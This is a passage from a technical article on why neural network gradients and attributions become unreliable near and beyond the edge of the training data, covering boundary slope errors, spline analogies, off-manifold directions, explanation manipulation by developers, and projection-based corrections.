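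Hein and colleagues tested how far from the training data this confidence appears by multiplying random-noise images by a growing factor until a classifier was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 28.1 for a dataset of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when the researchers moved those values back into it, the networks still assigned more than 95 per cent confidence to at least 98.7 per cent of the images.

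A training method designed to lower confidence on noise raised the MNIST factor to about 3 × 10¹⁵ but left the CIFAR-100 factor at 9.9. The radial basis function network, an older design, has units that respond only near particular points. Far from the data, it assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so not all classifiers extrapolate confidently the way ReLU networks do.

### When outputs move towards a constant

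In experiments on images and text, network outputs often approach a constant instead of growing without limit. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs tend towards the best prediction that ignores the input. With a squared-error loss, this is the average target value in the training data. For a standard classifier, it is the frequency of each class in that data. They found this pattern across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The unfamiliar inputs included rotated digits, noisy or blurred photographs, sketches, and reviews by new users.

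Training tunes each layer's weights to a few patterns that the training examples produce. An unfamiliar input produces signals that match these patterns poorly and so shrink from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which do not depend on the input. Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone give an output close to the best constant prediction.

The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of departure from the training data. Xu and colleagues and Hein and colleagues studied inputs that move ever further along a straight line, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of image and kept its pixel values in an ordinary range. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis also limits the length of the input vector. It covers networks with no biases in their hidden layers, where doubling the input doubles the output, apart from any final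 bias. A network can therefore respond weakly to unfamiliar patterns even if its output grows without limit along a line.

Hein and colleagues' MNIST network had an average confidence of 99 per cent on test digits but only 46 per cent on unscaled noise. After they made small adjustments to the noise to raise the network's confidence, the average rose to 100 per cent.

A network can give nearly constant outputs on unfamiliar inputs and still have a steep gradient at some of them, because similar outputs imply only that the average slope between the inputs is low. Kang and colleagues measured outputs rather than input gradients, and they report exceptions to the nearly constant output. When they shifted the pixels of digits slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, its outputs moved away from the constant. The outputs of a network that estimates age from faces also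 moved away from it when they added speckled noise, possibly because the network treated uneven texture as wrinkles. Where the gradient does shrink, a user may take low importance scores to mean that the features are unimportant, when the network has merely stopped responding to them.

### What normalisation changes

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between growing and constant outputs partly to softmax and partly to normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Kang and colleagues show that outputs can drift towards a constant without normalisation. Networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation all showed similar trends on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

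Layer normalisation does stop unlimited growth, however. For each input, it subtracts the mean μ of a layer's values z₁, …, zₙ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

z̃_j = (z_j − μ) / σ

Far along a straight line, the values grow in proportion to t, and their standard deviation usually does too, so the ratio approaches a constant. The slope then falls roughly as 1/t² along the line and roughly as 1/t in other directions. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single such normalization layer anywhere in an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps the average output bounded for every input. The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent, because no single bound holds for all the weight settings that fit the data equally well.

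Normalisation can improve predictions without improving gradients. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a surface area below a cutoff and tested them on larger ones. R² was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it, while on proteins below the cutoff the scores were almost the same, at about 0.60 and 0.58. But in their straight-line example, the normalised networks quickly levelled off outside the training data, so their gradients there were close to zero even though the true slope was constant. The unnormalised network continued the line and was closer to the truth.

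### When the slope is right beyond the data

A network extrapolates well when it continues a function the way the function itself continues. For example, a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval around zero can learn both straight arms and extend them with almost no error. Its gradient is then correct at any distance, 1 on the right and −1 on the left.

Rocha and colleagues derive two conditions for accurate extrapolation from such cases. The network must be able to represent the target function exactly, which for a ReLU network means the target must consist of linear pieces. The training data must also cover every bend in the target and part of each outermost piece. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but it will not continue the pattern after training on only three. A sigmoid network can also extrapolate well if the true function levels off, although its plateau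 may be close to the right height only because neither function can change much.

To learn a linear function of many features, a network needs training data in all directions. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same idealised setting, a two-layer ReLU network converges to the correct linear function as the data grows if the training distribution forms a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. With d features, as few as 2d examples are enough if they are d perpendicular vectors and their negatives.

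Suppose the target is 2x and all the training examples have positive x. Ordinary linear regression recovers the slope of 2 everywhere, including where x is negative. A ReLU network could instead compute 2 ReLU(x) + c ReLU(−x), which fits the examples perfectly for any c but has a slope of −c when x is negative. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, errors outside the training data were small when the examples covered all directions, and much larger when some features had only one sign or one feature never varied.

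A different activation function can also provide the match. In the same study, tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target well if the training range was wide enough, and two-layer networks with the activation z² extrapolated quadratics. Four-layer versions failed because stacking squares produces higher powers. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid subnetworks of different depths and reduced the mean squared error beyond the training data from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine wave. On a tanh target, which the standard network already suited, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

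Another option is to transform the features. If the parabola network receives x² instead of x, the target becomes a straight line with slope 1. The chain rule then gives a slope of 1 × 2x with respect to x, which is the correct 12 at x = 6. Xu and colleagues used this approach to predict the motion of objects under gravity. Their networks extrapolated poorly from the raw masses and positions but did better when the researchers supplied the inverse-square term from the law of gravity as a feature.

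This remedy depends on knowing the right transformation, and the training data may not be enough to identify it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates the problem with sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. Between −π and π the two differ by at most 0.007, so with limited or noisy data, periodic features and polynomial features can fit equally well. At 3π, sin(x) is 0 with a slope of −1, while the polynomial is about 796 with a slope of about 856.

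## Why slopes are least certain where the data ends

A network's slope can become unreliable before an input leaves the training range. Training determines the slope at a point only through nearby examples, and at the edge of the data these lie on one side. A one-sided estimate loses more accuracy in the slope than in the value, so a network can predict well at the edge and still have an inaccurate slope there. Each step of this argument needs qualification.

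### How examples determine a slope

Two examples a distance h apart, with outputs y₁ and y₂, give a slope of (y₂ − y₁)/h. If each output contains random noise with standard deviation s, the noise in that slope has a standard deviation of √2 s/h. When s and h are both 0.1, this is about 1.4, fourteen times the noise in either output. Two close examples therefore give an unreliable estimate of the slope, and a usable estimate needs many examples spread over some distance.

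For this reason, a good estimate of a function does not guarantee good estimates of its derivatives, as Dai, Tong and Genton (2016) warn in *Optimal Estimation of Derivatives in Nonparametric Regression*. Simulations in *Naive Penalized Spline Estimators of Derivatives Achieve Optimal Rates of Convergence* (2022) compared a standard smooth curve fit with the best fit of the same type that someone who knew the true function could choose. On a logarithmic scale, the standard fit's average error was about 0.5 per cent larger for the function, 17 per cent for the slope and 29 per cent for the second derivative.

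Distant examples help some models estimate a slope more than others. A linear model fits one slope to all the examples, so that slope is equally certain at the edge and in the middle, but if the true relationship curves, it is wrong at both ends. A network's slope can change from place to place, so the network is more accurate on curved relationships, but its slope at each point depends more on nearby examples.

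An input can lack neighbours on one side in one feature but not in others. For example, a loan applicant with the highest income in the training data may be of average age. The slope with respect to age can still be estimated from both younger and older applicants, although few of them will have similar incomes, while the slope with respect to income can be estimated only from applicants who earn less. But an input with many features is usually near the edge in at least one of them, as the cube calculation earlier showed, so most explanations of such inputs include at least one score based on examples from only one side.

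### A quadratic fitted by least squares

A quadratic is the simplest polynomial whose slope can vary. Suppose there are n examples spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, each with independent noise of variance s², and n is large. It helps to write the quadratic as

f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂(3x² − 1)/2

because its three terms are uncorrelated over evenly spread points, so least squares estimates each coefficient independently of the others. The variance of each estimate is s²/n divided by the average square of the term it multiplies. Those averages are 1, 1/3 and 1/5, so the variances are s²/n, 3s²/n and 5s²/n. Adding up their effects at a point x gives

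variance of the fitted value = (s²/n) × [1 + 3x² + 5(3x² − 1)²/4]

variance of the fitted slope = (s²/n) × [3 + 45x²]

| Position | Variance of value, in units of s²/n | Relative to centre | Variance of slope, in units of s²/n | Relative to centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| x = 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.8 | 14.25 | 4.8 |
| x = 0.9 | 5.99 | 2.7 | 39.45 | 13.2 |
| x = 1 | 9 | 4 | 48 | 16 |

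The slope of the fitted curve is c₁ + 3c₂x, so an error in c₂, which measures the curvature, has no effect on the slope at the centre but changes it by three times the error at the end. With 100 examples and s = 0.5, the standard deviation of the fitted value doubles from 0.075 at the centre to 0.15 at the end, while that of the slope quadruples from 0.087 to 0.35. The slope also loses certainty sooner. Halfway to the end, its variance is already almost five times what it was at the centre, while the fitted value is slightly more certain than at the centre.

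Far enough from the centre, variance grows more for the value than for the slope. As a multiple of its level at the centre, the variance of the value is 1 − 2x² + 5x⁴ and that of the slope is 1 + 15x², so the value's ratio overtakes the slope's at x = 1.84, well outside the data. If the examples follow a normal distribution instead of an even spread, the same method gives ratios of 1 + x⁴/3 for the value and 1 + 2x² for the slope, where x is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The slope's ratio is larger up to 2.4 standard deviations. At 3, where a sample of a few hundred typically ends, the ratio is 28 for the value and 19 for the slope. Both estimates are then poor, so a user who notices that a prediction looks inaccurate may at least have reason to distrust its gradient.

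This calculation is only an analogy for networks. Unlike a quadratic, which has three coefficients and one best fit, a network has thousands of weights and many equally good fits. The analogy is closest for the infinitely wide networks discussed earlier, because their slopes are weighted sums of the training outputs, as in a least-squares fit.

### Boundary estimates in statistics

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly with methods more flexible than a single quadratic. Local polynomial regression fits a low-degree polynomial to the examples in a window around each input. Near the end of the data, the window can no longer be centred on the input. Sidorenko and Riedel (1993), in *Optimal Boundary Kernels and Weightings for Local Polynomial Regression*, calculated the smallest mean squared error that such a method can achieve. This error includes both noise and bias, the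 systematic error that arises when the polynomial cannot follow the true curve. For a large number of regularly spaced examples, the error at the end is 4(q + 1)² times the error in the interior, where q is the order of the derivative. The ratio is therefore 4 for the value (q = 0), 16 for the slope (q = 1) and 36 for the second derivative (q = 2). The first two ratios match those for the quadratic because the best window has the same width at the end as in the interior, and so holds about the same number of examples.

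Slope estimates are much less certain when a window keeps only the inner half of its examples. *Debiased learning and forecasting of first derivative* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared a centred window with a one-sided window that reaches equally far but only inwards. With a quadratic fit, the variance of the slope was 128 times as large in the one-sided window. A factor of 16 comes from estimating at the end of the window instead of its centre, 2 from having half as many examples, and 4 from spreading them over half the distance. For a straight-line fit the ratio was only 8, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend low-degree polynomials at the boundary. They also recommend using any examples on the outer side, however few.

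The alternative is to keep the window centred and shrink it as it nears the end. Dai and colleagues describe the choice as a trade between noise and bias, and their formulas show how much noise a smaller window can add. For 100 examples evenly spaced between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, a straight line through 51 neighbouring examples in the interior estimates the slope with a standard deviation of about 0.1. At the second-to-last example, a centred window holds only one neighbour on each side, and the standard deviation rises to about 7. The last example has no neighbour on one side, so it can't have a centred window.

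Keeping all 51 examples brings the standard deviation back to about 0.1, but the fitted line gives the slope at the middle of the window, a quarter of the range away from the end. If the true function is x², that slope is too low by 0.5. Dai and colleagues recommend accepting this bias if the function is nearly flat at the boundary or the noise is large, and shrinking the window otherwise. A similar trade-off arises in a network, although no one chooses it. If the network's function bends to follow the last few examples, its slope there depends on their noise, and if it bends little, its slope reflects examples further from the edge.

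### Whether a preference for smooth functions fixes the slope

A serious objection to this argument is that a network does not fit each region of the data separately. Each weight affects the output for many inputs, and gradient descent tends to find smooth functions. That tendency might determine the slope at the edge even where the examples do not.

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, Jin and Montúfar (2020) proved that gradient descent brings a wide two-layer ReLU network with one input close to the function that fits the training data while adding as little curvature as possible to the network's starting function. With a particular choice of random starting weights, the result is the natural cubic spline through the examples, a curve made of cubic pieces that join without a jump in slope or curvature. Among all smooth curves through the points, this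 spline has the smallest total squared second derivative.

Only one natural cubic spline passes through a given set of points, so the preference for smoothness determines the slope. It would rule out network B from earlier, whose slope jumps just past the last training example. However, it determines the slope by assuming that the curvature falls to zero at both ends of the data. This assumption can be wrong, and its effect is easy to calculate for x².

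Suppose there are many examples of x², evenly spaced a distance h apart and ending at x = 3. Let Mᵢ be the spline's second derivative at example i. The smoothness conditions require that

Mᵢ₋₁ + 4Mᵢ + Mᵢ₊₁ = 12

The true second derivative, 2, satisfies this equation everywhere, but the natural spline must have M = 0 at the last example. The difference between M and 2 shrinks by a factor of about 3.7, and changes sign, with each step inwards. At x = 3, the spline's slope is about 6 − 0.58h instead of 6. The slope error is 0.15h one example further in and 0.04h at the next. Requiring smoothness therefore gives an accurate slope in the interior but a wrong one at the end.

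This pattern is general. According to *Smoothing parameter and model selection for general smooth models* (2015), the error of a cubic spline through noise-free points spaced h apart shrinks in proportion to h⁴ for the value and h³ for the slope, but natural splines reach these rates only far enough from the ends. Halving the spacing cuts the bound on the slope error by a factor of eight in the interior, but only halves the slope error at the end of the parabola.

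Statisticians fit noisy data with smoothing splines, curves that stay close to the examples while limiting curvature. Rice and Rosenblatt (1983), in *Smoothing Splines*, showed that the squared bias of a cubic smoothing spline and of its derivative, added up over the whole range, comes mainly from the regions near the boundary unless the true function meets special conditions there. In *Relaxed Boundary Smoothing Splines*, Oehlert (1992) noted that this bias can slow the estimate's overall improvement as data is added, and proposed a modified spline that avoids the problem. *Local Asymptotics of P-splines* (2012) proves that P-splines, a popular variant, converge more slowly at the boundary than in the interior.

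A smoothness assumption can still be better than none. *Divided Differences, Falling Factorials, and Discrete Splines* (2020) points out that natural splines can behave better near the boundary than splines without end conditions, which can vary widely with noise in the last few points. The natural spline reduces this variation but adds bias.

Networks with this same tendency toward smoothness are biased in the same way, so retraining may again fail to reveal a wrong slope. But their slopes may still differ somewhat. Jin and Montúfar's theorem concerns the curvature that training adds to the starting function, so a network that starts from a random function can keep part of that function's slope. It would keep the largest part at the ends, where a natural spline is least accurate.

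### The error of a ReLU network without noise

ReLU networks of ordinary width consist of straight pieces, and this produces a slope error even when the data contains no noise and the network fits it closely. Suppose a network has learned x² on the interval from −3 to 3, and its last piece is a chord of width h that meets the parabola at x = 3 − h and x = 3. Its slope is

[9 − (3 − h)²] / h = 6 − h

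The true slope at x = 3 is 6, so the gradient is too low by h, although the output there is exactly right. Between the two ends of the chord, the output is too high by at most h²/4. Rocha and colleagues give the general bound on this error as h² max|f″|/8, where f″ is the target's second derivative (2 in this case).

| Width of last piece | Largest error in the output | Error in the gradient at x = 3 |
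|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |

Reducing the width by a factor of ten reduces the error in the output by a factor of a hundred, but the error in the gradient by only a factor of ten. At a width of 0.1, the output near the edge is off by less than 0.03 per cent, which few users would notice, but the gradient is still 1.7 per cent too low.

Trained networks need not touch the curve at the ends of each piece. According to Rocha and colleagues, the straight line that best fits x² over an interval of width h is the chord shifted down by half its largest error, which halves the largest error in the output. Shifting a line does not change its slope, so the gradient is still too low by h. Rocha and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. As the number of examples rose from 5 to 150, the output error fell from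 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of creases in use rose only from 10 to 12. Twelve creases make 13 pieces with an average width of 0.46, which suggests a realistic size for h. If the last piece has that width and follows the chord, the gradient at x = 3 is about 8 per cent too low.

The same slope errors occur in the interior, but averaging can remove them there. On any chord of x² with width h, the error in the gradient runs from +h at the left end to −h at the right end and is zero in the middle. With pieces 0.5 wide, the slope is 1.5 just below x = 1 and 2.5 just above it. Averaging the gradient over inputs between 0.75 and 1.25 gives exactly 2, the true slope at x = 1, because the errors of the two pieces cancel.

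At x = 3, where the data ends, there is no piece on the other side to cancel the last piece's error. The last piece continues outwards with a slope of 5.5, so the average slope between 2.75 and 3.25 is also 5.5. Averaging over a wider range makes the estimate worse. Between 2 and 4 the average is 5.25, because it includes a shallower piece from inside the data but no steeper piece from outside it. Averaging only over inputs inside the data does not help either, because it gives the slope at a point further in.

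### Where trained networks make their largest errors

Experiments on physics formulas confirm that the output errors of trained networks can concentrate at the boundary. Mulle, Kang and Gong (2026), in *HiPreNets*, aimed for very high precision by training several small networks in sequence, each on the errors left by the previous ones. They used five formulas with two to six inputs, a million training examples for each, and smooth tanh units instead of ReLUs. For all five formulas, the remaining errors had sharp peaks, often along the boundary of the data.

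The largest error was highest relative to the typical error for the formula a(1/b − 1), a simplified expression for gravitational energy. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, was 0.0000026, but the largest error was 0.0020, about 770 times as big. On the other four formulas, the ratio was between 34 and 81. Training the additional networks reduced the root-mean-square error on this formula by a factor of 13, but the largest error by a factor of only 5. Mulle and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which averages squared errors over all examples, so removing a peak that affects very few of them barely lowers the loss.

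A peak of this kind must be extremely narrow. If both error figures come from the same million test points, the worst point accounts for about 60 per cent of the total squared error, and at most two others can have errors more than half as large. An ordinary test set can therefore underestimate the height of a peak. In a later experiment with wider networks on the same formula, the largest error was 0.000023 on one set of a million points and 0.00021, nine times as large, at a nearby point in another set drawn from the same distribution.

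A narrow peak in the output error implies a large error in the slope, because the slope error is the rate at which the output error changes. If the output error falls from 0.002 at the boundary to zero over a distance d, the slope error averages 0.002/d over that distance. That is a negligible 0.002 when d is 1, but 0.2 when d is 0.01 and 2 when d is 0.001. A network with a typical output error of a few millionths can therefore have a seriously wrong slope near the edge.

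The shape of the function may contribute to these peaks, along with missing neighbours. The formula a(1/b − 1) curves most sharply at the smallest values of b, so it is hardest to fit at one of its boundaries. Mulle and colleagues found that training on a slightly wider range reduced the errors at the old boundary, which suggests that missing neighbours matter. But errors do not always peak at an edge. In their largest example, a model of a power grid with 20 inputs, errors were greatest in the first few seconds of each simulation, when the grid was changing quickly. About three-quarters of the training examples came from the calmer period that followed.

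Mulle and colleagues measured errors in outputs, not gradients. A literature search found no study that directly measures how a trained network's gradient error varies with distance from the edge of its data. The claim that a network's gradients are least certain near that edge therefore rests on exact results for simpler models, the geometry of ReLU pieces, and indirect evidence from output errors. None of these shows how large the gradient error typically is in, say, a credit model with 50 features.

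### How slope errors change attributions

Gradient × input multiplies the error in a slope by the feature's value. A slope error of 0.5 becomes an attribution error of 0.25 at x = 0.5 and 1.5 at x = 3. In the parabola example with a last piece 0.5 wide, the attribution at x = 3 is 5.5 × 3 = 16.5 instead of 18.

The slope and the attribution are both off by 8 per cent, so multiplying by the input matters mainly when a user compares features. If another feature has a correct score of 17, it will wrongly rank above this one. Multiplying by the input also adds to the effect of noise. In the least-squares example, moving from x = 0.5 to x = 1 increases the standard deviation of the slope by a factor of 1.8 and that of gradient × input by a factor of 3.7.

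Gradient × input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, so a given error in the slope changes the score most at the edge farthest from zero. If a feature is standardised to have a mean of zero, the multiplier is largest in magnitude at the two edges. If the feature is a count that starts at zero, such as the number of missed payments, the score at the lower edge is zero whatever the slope. For an age that runs from 18 to 90, the multiplier is five times as large at the upper edge as at the lower one.

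The direction of the error depends on how the true function bends. A straight last piece has roughly the average slope of the function over its width, so the attribution is too small if the function gets steeper towards the edge, as x² does, and too large if it flattens, as it does with diminishing returns. For √x, a last piece from x = 4 to x = 9 has a slope of (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, while the true slope at x = 9 is 1/6. Gradient × input at x = 9 is then 1.8 instead of 1.5, which is 20 per cent too large. The natural cubic spline errs in the same directions, because it also understates the bend at the end of the data.

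The attribution can even have the wrong sign if the function turns around inside the last piece. For example, the function −(x − 2.8)² peaks at x = 2.8 and has a slope of −0.4 at x = 3. A chord from x = 2.5 to x = 3 has a slope of +0.1, so an explanation at x = 3 would indicate that increasing the feature raises the output when it actually lowers it. Errors due to noise, by contrast, can push an attribution in either direction.

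Integrated gradients largely avoids these errors when there is only one feature, as the earlier examples showed. With several features, completeness constrains only the sum of their scores, so it doesn't rule out errors that raise one feature's score and lower another's by the same amount.

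## Directions in which the training data never varies

An input can be at an edge of the data even when every feature is in the middle of its training range. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income and the tax paid on it, and everyone pays 40 per cent. An applicant with an average income has many close neighbours in the training data, but they all pay the same rate. Changing the tax figure by a dollar while income stays the same therefore moves the input off the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which the data lies. The input gradient includes a slope for this change, even though no training example shows its effect. Examples are missing on both sides of the input in an off-manifold direction, wherever the input lies, whereas at the end of a feature's range they are missing on only one side.

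### Why random starting weights survive training

In plain gradient descent, the weights w of a first-layer unit change at each step by

Δw = −η(δ₁x₁ + … + δₙxₙ)

Here η is the learning rate, xᵢ is the i-th training input, and δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's weighted sum for that input. Each step is a weighted sum of training inputs, so training can change w only within their span, the set of all such sums. Any component of w perpendicular to the span keeps its random starting value.

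*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses this fact in a proof about linear models, and *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) uses it for ReLU networks. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) points out that the same argument applies to later layers, with the previous layer's outputs in place of the inputs.

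A linear model is enough to see the effect. Suppose it predicts a credit limit that always equals income, using the formula w₁ × income + w₂ × taxes. Since taxes are 0.4 times income, any weights with w₁ + 0.4w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent can move the weights only along the direction (1, 0.4), so it stops at a different perfect fit for each starting point:

| Starting weights (income, taxes) | After gradient descent | After Adam |
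|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.5) | (1.08, −0.19) | (0.94, 0.14) |
| (−0.2, 0.6) | (0.63, 0.93) | (0.49, 1.29) |

All four trained models give the same predictions for every applicant who pays 40 per cent tax. But of the two models trained by gradient descent, paying more tax appears to lower the credit limit in one and raise it in the other.

The last column shows the result for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. The gradients for taxes are always 0.4 times those for income, but the division removes this difference, so both weights move by equal amounts. Adam therefore changes the component that gradient descent leaves unchanged. This change comes from how Adam scales its steps, since no example has an unusual tax rate, and the result still depends on the starting weights. If a feature is zero in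 every example, its gradients are also zero, and Adam leaves its weights at their starting values.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The training examples don't counteract this shrinkage in the perpendicular directions. Melamed and colleagues show that after T steps of gradient descent the perpendicular component is (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its starting size, where λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, 61 per cent of it remains after 100,000 steps and 0.7 per cent after a million. In the credit-limit example, weak decay over a long enough time would bring both models to about (0.86, 0.34). Their explanations would then agree, but only because weight decay had shrunk the perpendicular component in both models. The weights (1, 0), which give no weight to taxes, fit the data just as well.

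Many real datasets nearly obey an equation like the one for taxes, though few obey one exactly. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in MNIST. The other 631 account for the remaining 5 per cent, so their average variance is about 80 times smaller.

A direction in which the training data varies very little can be almost as unconstrained as one in which it never varies, because gradient descent learns slowly there. For a linear model with a squared-error loss and features centred on zero, each step shrinks the error in the slope along a direction with variance v by a factor of about 1 − ηv, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the error remains after 500 steps if v is 1, but 90 per cent remains after 100,000 steps if v is 0.0001.

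### How large the leftover slope is

Melamed and colleagues calculated the size of the leftover gradient in a two-layer ReLU network with d input features and m hidden units. They assumed that the data has no variation in ℓ perpendicular directions, that the weights start at a standard random scale, and that gradient descent trains only the first layer. If k units are on at a given input, the length of the perpendicular part of the gradient is very likely to lie between

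√(kℓ / 2md) and √(2kℓ / md)

The formula sums the random starting weights of the k active units. For images with 784 pixels that vary in only 32 directions, ℓ, the number of directions in which they never vary, is 752. If half the units are active, the perpendicular part has a length between 0.49 and 0.98, however long training lasts and however accurate the network becomes.

A slope of this size can change predictions. Melamed and colleagues proved that a fairly small step in a perpendicular direction can flip the network's classification, and that the same direction works for every input on the data subspace. The proof applies only when there are far more perpendicular directions than hidden units, which in the example above would limit the network to two or three units. They also trained a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions and measured how far an image had to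 move before its label changed. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased this distance in perpendicular directions and had almost no effect on it within the data subspace.

### Identical predictions with a chosen explanation

Leftover weights produce an arbitrary explanation by accident. Anders and colleagues proved that someone can also choose the explanation. Suppose the data lies on a d-dimensional manifold in a space of D features. For any classifier g and almost any target explanation t, there is another classifier that gives the same output as g at every point on the manifold and has a gradient explanation h with

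(1/D) × [(h₁ − t₁)² + … + (h_D − t_D)²] ≤ d/D

Training, validation and test errors do not change, because all of that data lies on the manifold. This match is stronger than the one in the theorem by Black and colleagues described earlier, which preserved only the labels.

The proof splits the gradient into d directions along the manifold and D − d directions off it. Outputs on the manifold determine the slopes along it, so the new classifier must have the same slopes as g in those d directions. Its slopes in the other D − d directions can take any value, so they are set to match the target exactly. The theorem rescales all scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each of the d fixed directions adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors.

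Anders and colleagues estimated d at about 30 for MNIST. With 784 pixels, the bound on the mean squared error is 0.038. If most scores are near zero, two quite different explanations could still meet this bound. The number of directions the data leaves free, about 754 of 784, is more informative.

A loan example by Anders and colleagues shows how easy the manipulation can be. A bank scores applicants by gender (1 for men and −1 for women) and income (scaled from 0 to 1), with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The model discriminates severely against women, and its gradient reveals this. The bank then adds taxes as a feature, always equal to 0.4 times income, and changes the score to

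0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

The new term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. For a woman with an income of 0.5, and therefore taxes of 0.2, the gradient × input attributions are:

| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.85 |
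| Manipulated | −0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | −0.85 |

Gender accounts for 95 per cent of the total size of the scores in the original model and 0.2 per cent in the manipulated one. Its score is still −0.9, but it would be too small to see on a bar chart scaled to fit the other two features. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same attributions here because the models are linear. Completeness holds for both models, since the huge income and taxes scores in the manipulated model almost cancel. Anyone who added the income and taxes scores would get 0.05 in both models and see the discrimination, but they would first need to know that the two features are linked.

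For image classifiers, Anders and colleagues could not write down the extra term, so they learned it by fine-tuning a copy of each network to keep its outputs close to the original's while moving its explanations towards a picture of the number 42. On MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, and CIFAR-10 photographs, the explanations reached a structural similarity to this picture of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on the first two datasets and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. The copies therefore matched the originals closely, but less exactly than the theorem allows.

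### Manipulation and accident

The training data determines neither the bank's slope nor the accidental slopes left over from the starting weights, but the two kinds differ in size and appearance. The bank used a coefficient of 1,000, while the starting weights limit an accidental slope to less than 1 in the calculation above. Accidental slopes also point in random directions, so they look like speckle in an image, while a manipulated explanation can look clean and convincing.

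Starting with smaller weights, using weight decay, or averaging over several retrained networks should therefore reduce the accidental part. None of these protects against a developer who wants to mislead, because the developer controls training and can manipulate every copy in the same way.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) confirms with a constructed test that more elaborate gradient methods share the weakness. The test compares two models that agree on all data that can occur and do not depend on a certain variable there, although one of them has a nonzero slope for that variable off the manifold. Four methods gave the variable a score of zero in one model and a nonzero score in the other: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, a version of integrated gradients for time series, and SmoothGrad, which averages the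 gradient over noisy copies of the input. All four correctly detected the variable in a third model that used it. Because the models were built for the test, the results show that the error is possible but not how common it is.

### Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold

Anders and colleagues proposed removing the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Their method projects the gradient at each input onto the tangent space, the flat space of directions along the manifold. If two classifiers have equal outputs everywhere on the manifold, their slopes along it must also be equal, so their projected gradients are identical.

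In the loan example, the off-manifold direction is (0, 0.4, −1). Removing it from the original weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and from the manipulated weights (0.9, 400.1, −1000) gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) in both cases, and gender is again the most important feature.

For images, the tangent space is unknown, so Anders and colleagues estimated it in two ways. For MNIST and the clothing images, they fitted a 30-dimensional flat space to each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. This method fails on CIFAR-10 because a photograph's nearest neighbours are often pictures of something else. For CIFAR-10, they instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, and used the directions in which its reconstructions change as those numbers change. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

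After projection, the explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike, and both contained less noise than before. Anders and colleagues also tried to manipulate the projected explanations directly, but had much less success, even when they gave the target explanation more than twice as much weight in training.

Integrated gradients is harder to correct, because most points on the path from the baseline lie off the manifold and have no tangent space. The correction therefore uses the tangent space at the input for the whole path. This worked in the experiments, but the proof does not cover it.

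### An exact correction for DNA sequences

Sometimes the constraint on the data is known in advance, so nobody has to estimate a tangent space. A network trained on DNA sequences usually receives four 0-or-1 features for each position, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T. The four always sum to 1, so no example shows what happens if they all increase together.

In a fully connected first layer, plain gradient descent adds the same amount to the sum of the four weights at every position, because each position always contains exactly one letter. Any difference between those sums at the start of training therefore remains at the end.

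Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, derive a correction that takes one line of code. The direction in which all four features increase equally is n = (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length 1. If the gradient at a position is G = (G₁, G₂, G₃, G₄), its component along n is (G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + G₄)/2. Multiplying this by n gives a vector whose four entries all equal μ, the mean of the four partial derivatives. Removing it leaves

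corrected Gₐ = Gₐ − μ

For example, the gradient (0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) has a mean of 0.6, and subtracting that mean gives (0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0). Before the correction, all four letters seemed to raise the output. The difference between any two letters' values stays the same, so the estimated effect of replacing A with C is −0.4 before and after.

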